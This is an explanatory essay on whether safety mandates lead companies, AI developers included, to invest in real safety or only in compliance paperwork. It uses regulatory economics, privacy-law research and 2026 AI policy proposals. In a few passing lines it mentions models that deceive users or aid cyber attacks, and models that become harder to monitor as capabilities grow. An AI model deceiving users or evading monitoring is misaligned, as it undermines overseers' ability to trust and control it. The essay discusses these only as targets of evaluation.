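# Does safety regulation make companies invest in safety, or only comply? Evidence from other industries and from AI

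## What counts as safety investment and how a company decides on it

Safety regulation requires companies to limit the harm their products and operations can do to workers, customers and bystanders. In the United States it goes back at least to the early twentieth century, when Congress put federal inspectors into meat-packing plants. Governments have since extended it to factories, medicines, cars, banks and nuclear power stations, and legislatures have recently begun to write similar duties for companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). People have long disagreed about whether a legal duty to be safe leads a company to put more money and people into preventing harm or into showing the authorities that it has obeyed.

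An AI company that hires ten people because of a new law could have them spend the year trying to get its model to help with a cyber attack or deceive its users, and passing what they find to engineers who can retrain it. It could instead have them document, in the format the regulator prescribes, that the company looked for such behaviour. Either way, the company would spend the same on salaries and could truthfully call them safety staff. Searching for dangerous behaviour can lower the risk directly, whereas documents lower it only if somebody reads them and acts.

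*Safety investment* means money, staff or computing power that a company uses to reduce the chance or size of harm. It covers safety research, safeguards and evaluations (structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do). *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) also includes collecting or generating extra training data and additional alignment training, which steers a model towards the behaviour its developer wants. *Compliance spending* is whatever a company spends to meet a legal duty and show that it has done so, whether or not this reduces harm.

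These categories overlap. When a law requires an evaluation, the money a company spends on it is compliance spending, but the evaluation may also be real research that finds an unsuspected fault. A lawyer's memo on filing deadlines is only compliance spending. Much of the work falls between these two examples. *Substantive compliance* meets a duty by changing the product or the work in a way that lowers risk. *Symbolic compliance* meets it with policies, offices and reports, without changing either. Symbolic compliance need not involve deceit. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational corporations and found that companies under identical pressures let practice drift from policy in different ways and for different reasons, sometimes intentionally and sometimes without anyone planning it.

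*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a workshop at which practitioners considered the requirements of AI regulation. They thought that duties serving users or developers, such as human oversight, logging and performance monitoring, had a high impact. They considered technical documentation and formal risk management low-impact despite the considerable effort involved, and thought these mainly served auditors and regulators. These are opinions, and nobody at the workshop measured harm. The paper also acknowledges that outsiders cannot oversee a self-interested organisation without evidence, so a document may be worth having even if it doesn't help the engineer who writes it.

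*Additional investment* is safety investment that the company would not have made without the rule. If a company already spends $50 million a year on evaluations and a new law requires $40 million worth of those same evaluations, the company can record $40 million as both compliance spending and safety investment, even though the law has led to no additional investment.

### From a rule to less harm

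Any claim that a safety rule works depends on three steps: the rule changes what the company spends, the spending changes the product or the way people work, and that change reduces harm. Dudley, who studies regulation at George Washington University, outlines a similar chain for reviewing rules after they take effect, from a policy's design through its enforcement to a change in behaviour. A rule can succeed at one step and fail at the next, so higher safety budgets and fewer injuries are each only weak evidence of the other.

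Some testimony from inside AI companies suggests that rules affect spending. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research, describes several studies in which staff pointed to regulatory risk to get funding for their work, telling managers that the work was a condition of operating in regulated markets. They cited upcoming laws as well as laws already in force, and the argument was most effective in companies with established legal and compliance departments. However, this testimony doesn't show how much the managers would have granted anyway. Measuring that requires a comparison, which Dudley suggests building into the rule through different starting dates, different size thresholds, or a neighbouring jurisdiction without the rule.

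A company can also spend money on safety without changing how it works. A Massachusetts law, the Toxic Use Reduction Act, requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to trace them through the plant and write a plan for using less. The plans stay confidential, and firms don't have to carry them out. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) cites a survey in which about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. That figure is self-reported and may include facilities that carried out only a few projects. Still, Coglianese and Lazer plausibly suggest that a firm may never look for cheap improvements because it doubts the search will pay for itself, but once the law forces it to search, it finds changes it wants to make in its own interest.

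That mechanism stops working when the measures in the plan would cost the firm more than they save it. The regulator then has to make the firm both plan and carry out the plan. Coglianese and Lazer think this is probably the most common case. In their analysis, enforcing only the second step can backfire, because a firm that must carry out whatever it plans has a reason to stop planning, or to hide from the regulator the options that would help the public at the firm's expense.

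A company can comply fully with a rule and still fail to reduce harm. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish a gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends, and argue that the second has become more prevalent and consequential. A strict ban on racial variables in an AI model could leave the second kind of gap. Companies could easily obey the ban in full, but Coglianese and Crum (2025) point out in *Leashes, not guardrails* that the model may still discriminate by picking up other variables that correlate with race, such as zip codes.

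Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, goes further and argues that curing symbolic compliance can make this problem worse. Where outsiders struggle to observe what companies do, trace causes and measure results, whoever writes the standard will want concrete, uniform requirements and strong incentives, so that nobody can fake compliance. But uniform requirements work badly for varied problems with tangled causes, and they leave companies little room to use judgement. Wijen's argument is conceptual, illustrated with voluntary sustainability labels, on which studies have reached conflicting results. Statutes enforced by inspectors differ from labels, but the trade-off seems likely to apply to them too wherever nobody yet knows which practices reduce the harm.

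### Kinds of rule

Coglianese and Lazer divide a company's activity into planning, acting and output, and classify rules by which of these they regulate.

A design standard, also called a technology-based standard, applies to the acting stage and specifies the equipment or steps a company must use. For example, a law might require seat belts in every new car. A performance standard applies to output and specifies the result, but lets the company choose the method. Coglianese and Crum use the example of car brakes, where an AI-assisted braking system could reasonably face the same test as any other.

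A management-based rule requires a company to analyse its own risks, write a plan and follow it, but doesn't set the result the company must achieve. Some versions, including the Massachusetts law, don't require the company to follow the plan. The standard example of a management-based rule is Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points, a food-safety system that the US Department of Agriculture imposed on meat and poultry processors in 1996. The processor charts each stage of production, identifies the points where it could remove or reduce a hazard, and sets a limit for each point. It also chooses its own technology and decides how often to check, what to do when a reading breaches a limit, and how to keep records. Government inspectors can examine the plan and the records and take their own samples.

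Under a disclosure duty, a company must publish facts about itself, such as its emissions of toxic chemicals. Coglianese and Lazer treat disclosure as a goal in its own right when it is meant to inform the public, and as a basic management-based rule when it is meant to make managers notice and worry about what their company emits. Approval before sale is the most demanding arrangement. An American drug company may not market a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed the evidence and judged it safe and effective, so all revenue from the medicine depends on the regulator's decision. A meat processor, by contrast, does not need advance approval of its hazard plan.

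Coglianese and Lazer argue that the kind of rule that suits an industry depends on what it costs government to measure output and to prescribe methods. Performance standards require output that officials can measure cheaply, while design standards require similar companies and stable technology. Management-based rules have their strongest case where officials can neither measure the output nor prescribe the method, because the companies know far more than the regulator does. Coglianese and Crum argue that AI fits this case because the systems, their uses and their possible harms are too varied and change too fast for fixed requirements. The same conditions also make symbolic compliance easy, because a regulator who cannot measure the result will have trouble telling a serious risk analysis from one that only looks thorough.

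Unlike all of these, liability sets no requirement in advance and makes the company pay after harm has occurred. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability with regulation on four counts: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm in full, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), shows that neither is enough alone, because regulators know too little about the risk and the threat of a lawsuit weakens when the company may escape suit or lack the money to pay. It finds that using both is generally better.

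### A simple model of the spending decision

A little arithmetic shows why a company might spend too little without any rule, and what a rule or a court would have to change. Let x be what the company spends on safety, H the harm if things go wrong, p the chance of that harm if the company spends nothing, and s the share of the harm that the company would itself bear, through damages, lost customers or damaged property. The company picks x to make this sum as small as possible:

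x + s·H·p·e^(−x)

The x at the front is the cost of the safety work. The rest is the company's own expected loss, which shrinks as it spends more. The factor e^(−x) means that every additional unit of spending cuts the remaining chance of harm to about 37% of what it was, so the early money does the most good. Another dollar is worth spending as long as it saves the company more than a dollar of expected loss. The saving per dollar is s·H·p·e^(−x), and the company stops where that equals one, which gives

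x = ln(s·H·p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the result is negative, the company spends nothing.

For example, suppose a harm of $100 billion has a 1% chance of happening. In units of $100 million, the harm is 1,000 units and the expected harm, H·p, is 10 units, or $1 billion. A company that would bear 10% of the harm has s·H·p = 1, and because ln(1) = 0, it spends nothing on safety. A company that would bear all of it spends ln(10), which is about 2.3 units, or $230 million.

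| Share of the harm the company bears | What it spends | Chance of harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | nothing | 1% |
| 20% | about $70 million | 0.5% |
| 50% | about $160 million | 0.2% |
| 100% | about $230 million | 0.1% |

Spending $230 million on safety work would be well worth it for the public, since it would remove $900 million of expected harm. The company that bears a tenth of the harm would gain only $90 million, so it does not fund the work.

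The numbers are illustrative and sensitive to how effective safety spending is. If $50 million were enough to cut the chance to 37%, the company bearing 10% would spend about $35 million instead of nothing.

The most similar published model comes from computer security. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) examined how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information. They also assumed that each extra dollar buys less protection than the one before. For two broad classes of problem, they found that the best amount never exceeds 37% of the expected loss and is usually well below that. The $230 million above is 23% of the $1 billion expected loss. They also found that a firm may do best to spend little or nothing on extremely vulnerable information, because protecting it costs too much. In the simple model, by contrast, a higher chance of harm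 never lowers spending.

Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses, and a $100 billion harm is surely one. They assumed a risk-neutral firm, one that cares only about the average outcome, which they considered unrealistic for large enough losses. Tsoy's model of AI companies, which uses a safety-cost formula that matches one of Gordon and Loeb's, also leaves out catastrophic risk. Fear of ruin could lead a company to spend more on safety than the formula gives. The possibility of bankruptcy leads it to spend less, because a company cannot lose more than it has.

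Shavell's two weaknesses of liability both lower s, the share of the harm a company expects to pay for. A company worth $20 billion can pay at most a fifth of a $100 billion harm, which lowers its best level of spending to about $70 million. If there is also only an even chance that victims would sue and win, its expected share falls to 10% and its best level of spending to zero. The actual value of s has to be estimated from evidence. *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* (Farrow and Szanton, 2016), which extended Gordon and Loeb's work, used legal cases to estimate roughly how much harm falls on outsiders and how much of it the law makes firms bear.

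Contracts can also raise s. Tsoy distinguishes the upstream developer, which builds a general-purpose model, from the downstream companies that adapt it for a particular use. Tsoy assumes that only the downstream companies bear the direct costs of accidents. The upstream developer still has some reason to invest, because customers will pay higher fees for a safer model. But those fees don't cover the full value of its safety work, so it may invest too little.

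Liability is meant to raise s. A rule can instead set a safety floor, a minimum level of safety or safety effort, and penalize companies that fall below it. A company's incentive to meet the floor depends on the expected penalty, which is the chance of being caught and punished multiplied by the size of the punishment. The company can also respond more cheaply by complying only symbolically. Hawn and Ioannou describe managers as choosing among inaction, symbolic compliance and substantive compliance according to how much the issue seems to matter and what they expect action to cost and bring in.

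If the law required the company that bears 10% of the harm to do the full $230 million of safety work, complying would cost it $240 million, including the $10 million of expected loss that remains. Now suppose that $10 million of paperwork would look the same to an inspector. The paperwork would leave the risk unchanged, so the company would still face $100 million of expected loss. Its total cost would be $110 million, about $130 million less than doing the work. If inspectors detected the substitution one time in ten, the fine would have to exceed $1.3 billion before the real work became cheaper.

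## The view that mandates make companies invest

The case for mandates rests on four premises. The first three are that companies bear only part of the harm they cause, that buyers can't see how safe a product is, and that a company that spends heavily on safety when its rivals don't is at a competitive disadvantage. The fourth is that a demanding standard creates a market for safety methods that nobody would otherwise pay to develop.

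### Why companies would spend too little

If somebody built a biological weapon with the help of an AI model, most of the victims would not be the developer's customers, and the developer could not afford to compensate them. In the spending model above, a company that bears 10% of a $100 billion harm spends nothing on safety. A mandate can require the $230 million of spending that would be best for the public, whatever share of the harm the company bears, so the regulator doesn't need to know whether victims would sue or how much the company could pay. Complying leaves the company $140 million worse off than spending nothing, but it reduces the expected harm to everyone else by $810 million.

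The regulator needs to know roughly how large the risk is. If the chance of harm were 0.1% instead of 1%, spending the same $230 million would reduce expected harm by only $90 million, and the public would be better off without the rule. For the most serious AI risks, estimates of that chance differ enormously.

Customers could close some of the gap by paying more for safer products, but only if they can recognise them. A business choosing between two AI models can quickly compare their prices and answers, but it can't easily find out which developer searched harder for dangerous behaviour. Even capability is difficult to check from outside. OpenAI recently published its models' scores on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the scores come from the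 company's internal code and outsiders can't verify them. Publishing better information would help, but even well-informed customers have little reason to pay for strangers' safety.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks the market also pushes companies toward safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practice at one company spreads to others. When recruits join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, though this is his own account of his company's influence. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may name a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about how much it matters in recruiting.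 Amodei also says that the commercial race to the bottom is very real.

Safety work also takes time, and a company that delays can lose ground to close rivals. Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. In The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* (2026), Amodei calls this a very substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. InfoCom reports that OpenAI also said its recent pause in training and evaluating its most capable models hurt its competitive position, and that it had made such choices without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards.

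A small extension of the spending model shows how this can stop companies from being as careful as they would like. Suppose two rivals would each bear half of the $100 billion harm from their own models. For each company, $160 million of safety work would cut its expected loss from $500 million to $100 million. But the work delays the product, and if only one company does it, $300 million of its profit moves to the other. The table gives the total cost to one company, counting profit taken from the rival as a saving.

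| | Rival does the work | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Company does the work | $260 million | $560 million |
| Company skips it | $200 million | $500 million |

Each company saves $60 million by skipping the safety work, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip it and face a cost of $500 million each, when doing the work together would have reduced that to $260 million each. This gives both a reason to ask for a rule requiring them to do the work. They lose that reason if they bear only 10% of the harm. Doing the work together would then cost each of them $180 million, against $100 million if neither did it, so they would oppose the rule even though it was still good for the public.

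Anthropic's conduct fits this account. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that the company now waits 14 days before it lets a newly trained model do research to make future models more capable. For a law that would bind every leading developer, Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days. Competition is an obvious reason for the difference, though probably not the only one. But delay may hurt companies less than they suggest. Anthropic's shares rose more than 10% on the day Amodei announced the postponement, although they were recovering from a fall the week before and the company had other news.

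The remedy works only if the rule covers every relevant company. Amodei argues that a single company's defection could put the public at risk even if all the others behaved well, and an American law would not bind Chinese developers. He proposes combining domestic rules with tighter controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment. Abiri (2025), a legal scholar, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that a lead in AI doesn't last, so it isn't worth sacrificing safety to protect it. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. But rivals that close can also overtake a company that slows down, which helps explain why companies fear acting alone.

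### How a standard could produce new methods

For many AI risks, safety methods are immature or don't exist, though the argument so far has assumed that companies can buy them. A law requiring companies to use such methods would achieve little unless it also led someone to develop them.

In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the economist John Hicks argued that when one input to production becomes more expensive relative to the others, companies try to invent ways of using less of it. Economists call this induced innovation. High wages encourage labour-saving machines, and the oil shock of the 1970s encouraged more efficient cars and heating. A safety law can work in a similar way by making danger costly to companies. If a developer may not release a model until it passes a test, a cheaper or more reliable way of making models pass is worth money to that developer and to any outside firm that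 can sell it. Before the law, the same invention might have had hardly any customers.

Michael Porter of Harvard made a bolder claim about environmental rules in 1991 and developed it with Claas van der Linde in 1995. They argued that strict but well-designed regulation leads companies to discover cleaner and more efficient ways of working, and that the savings can exceed the combined cost of complying and innovating. Companies in the country that regulates first can also gain experience and patents before foreign competitors face similar rules. Critics usually object that a profit-seeking company would already have found any worthwhile savings. Defenders reply that companies overlook opportunities, which may be true of the Massachusetts firms that found worthwhile changes only after the law made them look.

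Economists distinguish a weak form of the Porter hypothesis, in which regulation spurs some innovation, from a strong form, in which the gains to the regulated companies outweigh their costs. Studies have found more support for the weak form. The case for safety mandates needs only the weak form, because the mandates are meant to protect other people. The rule in the first example would still be worth having even if the company remained $140 million worse off. However, the innovation has to reduce harm, and the weak form would also count innovation that doesn't, such as better software for filling in risk reports.

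Abiri goes further than the argument requires, claiming that environmental standards "did not kill the auto industry; they created Tesla and BYD". Standards probably helped these two electric-car makers, but both also benefited from subsidies and falling battery prices.

Some laws use *technology forcing*, which means they deliberately set a standard that existing technology cannot meet, so that companies must develop something new. In 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut emissions of carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by 90% within about five years, a standard no mass-produced car could meet. The government postponed the full requirement more than once, but carmakers fitted most new American cars with catalytic converters, which clean the exhaust, starting with the 1975 model year.

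Those postponements point to a weakness in technology forcing. The regulator has to guess what engineers can achieve, and if it expects too much, it must either relent or shut down an industry. Companies know this and may bet on a delay instead of doing the research. The threat of enforcement is more believable when a company that fails to meet the standard would lose only its next product.

Two recent proposals for AI would work this way. Amodei would block the training or deployment of models above certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026), though he names no levels. OpenAI would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model was about to cross a set capability threshold. InfoCom reports that OpenAI wants the criteria for the first threshold to focus on whether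 people can monitor what the model is doing, which OpenAI has found gets harder as models improve. Under either proposal, a company could keep selling its current models but would need better safety methods to move on to the next, more profitable one.

Amodei's waiting period would also change companies' incentives. For 60 to 90 days, a company could use a much more capable model for safety work but not to advance its successors. Normally, using its best model for safety research takes time away from building a better product. The waiting period would temporarily remove much of that tradeoff.

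### What AI companies have asked for

Anthropic set out a detailed proposal in 2026. California and New York already require developers to publish a safety framework and explain how they evaluated their models. Anthropic supported state laws of this kind, but its *Policy on the AI Exponential* now argues that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient". A company with a weak safety programme can comply with a disclosure law by describing the programme accurately.

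The proposal would add regular risk reports, a published review by at least one qualified independent evaluator, and a security programme covering the whole development environment. Government could block or deter the deployment of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. In the spending model, the required activities set a minimum for x, and the fines raise the expected penalty for falling below it. Requiring companies to hire evaluators would also create demand for a small profession, which Anthropic wants governments and industry to help fund.

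On 30 November 2026, several companies made appeals within hours of one another. Amodei asked Congress for mandatory risk assessments, testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, and evaluators inside every leading developer with roughly the access of an employee. He also asked for the waiting period and for legislation on how fast capabilities may advance across the industry. Under his proposals, the government could block training and internal use as well as commercial release. Diario TI reports that he wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine.

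Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, argue in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) for limits on how capable "superintelligence" becomes relative to people. The company wants shared standards so that developers who take more precautions aren't at a commercial disadvantage. InfoCom points out that the text leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. Only Amodei's essay spells out a law that would make common safeguards binding. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact, and that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft said there was "no path forward without regulation".

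These companies already do some of what they are asking Congress to require. Thezvi notes that the major developers test their models before release and also use outside testers, so a duty to test might bring little additional investment from them. It would matter more for a company that now does less, or if a bad result could stop a release. He also says that companies that promised outside evaluators employee-like access have not fully delivered it, partly to protect their intellectual property. A legal duty could help there, since a company could no longer cut back its promise when keeping it became inconvenient.

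Some politicians think no amount of required safety work would be enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

### The suspicion of self-interest

Companies rarely ask for expensive rules, and critics suspect that the leading developers want them because the rules would hurt competitors more. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that large developers can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they have a single family of models, but that these costs would be too high for the many small custom models that businesses use. Fixed costs do take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If audits and reports cost $50 million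 a year, that is 10% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.1% for one that earns $50 billion.

Anthropic proposes exempting small companies. Its rules would apply only to models whose training takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations), and only if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. A start-up that adapts an existing model for hospitals would fall far below those limits. The exemption deals with most of Sacks's complaint, if Congress keeps the thresholds. But it also leaves out smaller models, which safety advocates have long warned about, particularly those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. Lowering the thresholds to cover them would bring back the burden Sacks describes.

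Exempting small firms doesn't settle whether a rule favors one large firm over another. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom and that regulation changes those incentives. He objects to who is proposing the rules, since Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei first called for a slower pace. A rule that slows everyone could help the leader keep its lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture before.

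Parts of Amodei's proposal are hard to explain as a bid for protection. A company seeking protection would want a federal law that overrode stricter state laws and shielded companies that complied from lawsuits. In passages thezvi quotes, Amodei says that states should be free to go further in most areas and that compliance should not protect a company from liability.

The argument about competition predicts that a company already paying for safety work will support a mandate out of self-interest, because it gains when its rivals have to pay too, whether or not it also cares about the public. Its motive is therefore weak evidence about whether the mandate would reduce harm. The motive is a better reason to be careful about details such as which tests count and who may carry them out, because a company that helps write those rules can choose tests it already passes.

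## The view that mandates mostly buy paperwork

A company that already passes the required tests can obey a safety law without making its product safer. Critics of mandates think many companies do roughly this, whether or not anyone plans it. They argue that the law rewards what officials can see, such as an office, a policy or a signed report, and that these cost less to produce than safety does. Much of their evidence comes from civil rights and privacy law, where researchers have studied how companies put vague duties into practice.

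### Why the forms separate from the work

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt many of their departments and procedures because laws require them or because professions and the public expect them, even where the work doesn't need them. Having the expected structures makes an organisation look responsible, which helps it attract resources and survive.

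But those structures may get in the way of the work. For example, a rule that every design must pass a five-stage review can delay engineers who have to fix a fault by Friday. The company would look reckless if it dropped the review and would lose time if it enforced it strictly. It can avoid both problems by keeping the rule but not making engineers follow it closely. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. It also gives managers a reason to avoid close inspection, since an inspector who compared the review with the engineering would notice that they didn't match.

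On this account, companies will respond to a new safety law by appointing safety officers quickly and changing their engineering slowly, if at all. The argument is theoretical, though, and doesn't establish how often that happens.

### How companies come to define compliance

Decoupling is risky for a company if judges or regulators check whether its practices match its paperwork. American courts often didn't check, and Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, spent much of her career studying why. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not define it or explain how employers could show that they had treated people fairly. *Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) recounts Edelman's finding that employers left the details to personnel managers and lawyers, who saw the task mainly as avoiding lawsuits. They wrote anti-discrimination policies, opened diversity offices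 and set up complaint procedures, and colleagues at other companies copied them.

The courts then gave these structures legal weight. In 1986 the Supreme Court suggested that a better complaint procedure might have helped an employer defend itself against a harassment claim. In 1998 it made reasonable efforts to prevent and correct harassment part of a formal defence. According to Edelman, judges first mentioned such structures, then treated them as relevant, and finally accepted their mere existence as proof of compliance. She called this legal endogeneity, meaning that the law comes partly from the organisations it is supposed to control.

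Edelman and four colleagues tested this in *When organizations rule* (2011), using a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges deferred more to employers' structures over time. They were most likely to defer when the plaintiff had little power, or when the legal theory required them to rule on something about the organisation that nobody could observe directly. A court deciding whether an AI developer had taken enough care over a model's hidden tendencies would face the same difficulty.

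Krieger, Best and Edelman found in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (2015) that employers were much more likely to win when judges accepted structures such as anti-discrimination policies without examining them. This is a correlation in written opinions, and a judge who has already decided for the employer may cite its policy to justify the decision. Even so, a lawyer who read those opinions would sensibly advise an employer to have a policy.

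### Privacy programmes

Waldman, a law professor, thinks the same is happening to privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to build in privacy "by design" but doesn't make clear what that involves. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices privacy in the United States, requires "adequate" notice to consumers but has never defined "adequate". Both also rely heavily on procedures. For instance, the GDPR requires a company to assess the likely effects on people before it uses their data in a high-risk way.

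To see how companies interpret these duties, Waldman went to industry conferences and interviewed privacy staff from technology, aerospace, retail, finance and travel companies. He surveyed and interviewed people at technology companies and their compliance-software vendors, and watched the vendors demonstrate their products. He also drew on interviews with engineers, lawyers and privacy professionals conducted over twenty months.

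Privacy professionals and lawyers interviewed about the GDPR knew that it concerned risks to individuals, but some said that company programmes tended to focus on fines, lawsuits and bad publicity. Eleven of thirteen compliance professionals agreed with a New York executive who said "we document everything so we have a log when someone comes after us". A former Google employee remembered a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead".

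These interviews are evidence of how such a programme can go wrong, but not of how many do. Waldman found many of his interviewees at conferences and through referrals, so they may not be typical. He didn't compare companies before and after a law took effect, or measure whether people's privacy got worse. The Google interview took place in 2016 and the New York one in 2017, before the GDPR applied, so they aren't evidence of how companies behaved once European regulators could fine them. A company can also keep a log for a future lawsuit and still do the work properly, just as hospitals treat patients while keeping records partly for their lawyers.

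Earlier research by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, which Waldman discusses, gave a more favourable picture. They interviewed chief privacy officers regarded as leaders in the field, who said they treated the law as a minimum and talked about keeping customers' trust. Both accounts could be accurate, since Waldman found in his own earlier interviews that engineers made privacy decisions case by case and often put speed first, whatever the privacy office intended. According to a review in Jotwell, his 2021 book, *Industry Unbound*, describes companies that employ well-meaning, well-trained privacy staff and then limit their influence over products. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove wrote on his blog TeachPrivacy that many of the book's criticisms need an answer, but that he still thinks many privacy programmes are generally good.

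### Checking the records and rewarding what shows

Michael Power, an accounting professor, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that outside checks often miss programmes that exist only on paper. Auditors can't watch everything a large organisation does, so they check whether it has a system for controlling its work and whether the records show that the system ran. Organisations learn to build systems that are easy to audit. Eventually a clean audit may reveal little about the work, even if it reveals a good deal about the records. Auditors of an AI developer could confirm that staff had logged every required test without running any tests on the model themselves.

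Waldman gives an example that comes close to this. Under a 2011 settlement with the FTC, Google had to hire an outside assessor about every two years. The first assessment concluded that Google had a process for identifying privacy risks and cited Google's own answers as the evidence. Its wording closely followed the FTC's order. Waldman read a redacted copy, so the assessors may have seen more than the public could. But this kind of assessment rests on management's assertions, which gives the company some control over the result.

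In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why paying for the measurable part of a job can make the rest of it worse. If a worker's tasks compete for time and the employer can measure only some of them, a stronger reward for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. The usual example is a school that drills pupils for a standardised test and neglects everything else.

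A team of ten at an AI company can serve as another. Let d be the number of people who write documents, which the regulator can count, while the other 10 − d search for dangerous behaviour, which it can't. Suppose the company values the two kinds of work as

b·√d + a·√(10 − d)

where b and a are the weights it gives to documents and to searching. The square roots mean that each extra person on a task adds less than the one before. The company does best with d = 10·b²/(a² + b²). If it weights the two equally, five people write and five search. If a new law makes documents twice as valuable to the company, eight write and two search. The company has complied more thoroughly, and it now does less than half as much searching as before.

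The result assumes that the team stays at ten, though a company might hire more people in response to the law. It also assumes that the tasks compete for the team's time. If nobody could write a convincing document without doing the search first, rewarding documents would produce more searching. Holmström and Milgrom recognised this and concluded that when tasks do compete, weak rewards for the measurable task, or none, can be better than strong ones. A regulator that can't observe the important work might therefore do harm by fining companies heavily over the paperwork. Companies also sometimes game the measured task, as carmakers did when they designed diesel engines to pass emissions tests.

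### What the paperwork costs

Suppose, in the spending model, that the law requires $230 million of safety work, but only 40% of the money goes to work that lowers risk. The other $138 million pays for policies and reports that don't affect risk. The useful $92 million is 0.92 units, so the chance of harm falls from 1% to 1% × e^(−0.92), or about 0.4%. If the full amount had gone to work that lowers risk, the chance would have fallen to 0.1%.

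| Share of the money that lowers risk | Chance of harm that remains | Expected harm removed | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | $900 million | $670 million |
| 40% | 0.4% | $600 million | $370 million |
| 20% | 0.6% | $370 million | $140 million |
| None | 1% | nothing | loss of $230 million |

If companies waste 60% of the money, the rule loses only a third of its benefit, because the first dollars do the most good. On these numbers, the rule's benefits cover its cost as long as about 11% of the spending goes to safety. A mandate can therefore be worthwhile even if companies spend most of their compliance budgets on paperwork.

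The conclusion is much weaker if the company would have done some of the work anyway. If it was already spending the $92 million voluntarily, the law adds $138 million of paperwork and no safety investment. The calculation also assumes that the company does the most useful work first, which may not be true of a company that chooses work because it is easy to document.

### The same complaint about AI rules

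In 2025 and 2026, people who wanted fewer AI rules mostly complained about cost. In autumn 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that aimed to leave AI companies "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" and set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Sacks's objection to Amodei's plan was also about cost.

Opponents of AI rules often point to the GDPR. *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (Vinals Musquera and Brennen, 2026) cites studies in which the GDPR's compliance costs diverted resources from product development. One paper, covering 61 countries, found that profits fell by an average of 8% at firms heavily exposed to European markets. Profits fell further at small technology companies, while big providers of IT services had no significant decline.

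These figures show that the law was expensive, but not that the money went on paperwork, because real privacy protection also costs money and would reduce profits too. Vinals Musquera and Brennen recommend clear and stable rules rather than fewer rules. They consider the evidence on regulation and innovation mixed, but find more consistent evidence that companies hold back investment when they can't tell what the rules are or how officials will enforce them.

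People who want stronger rules, including Anthropic, make a similar complaint about transparency laws. Most leading developers already publish safety frameworks, so requiring them to publish one adds little. Requiring them to follow it as well could even backfire, because a company can protect itself by promising very little. Those who accept this reasoning conclude that the government must be able to judge the models themselves and stop their release.

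Waldman also wants regulators to check more than paperwork. He proposes more specific rules, properly independent audits and a right for individuals to sue. Specific rules would give companies less room to define compliance for themselves. But for AI, regulators could write precise requirements for the wrong practices, a danger Wijen described.

### How paperwork can lead to real change

Supporters of these duties reply that a document can be useful even if the company wrote it reluctantly. When Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019) covered Waldman's research, the privacy lawyer Al Gidari called it a "false conclusion" that assessments weren't working.

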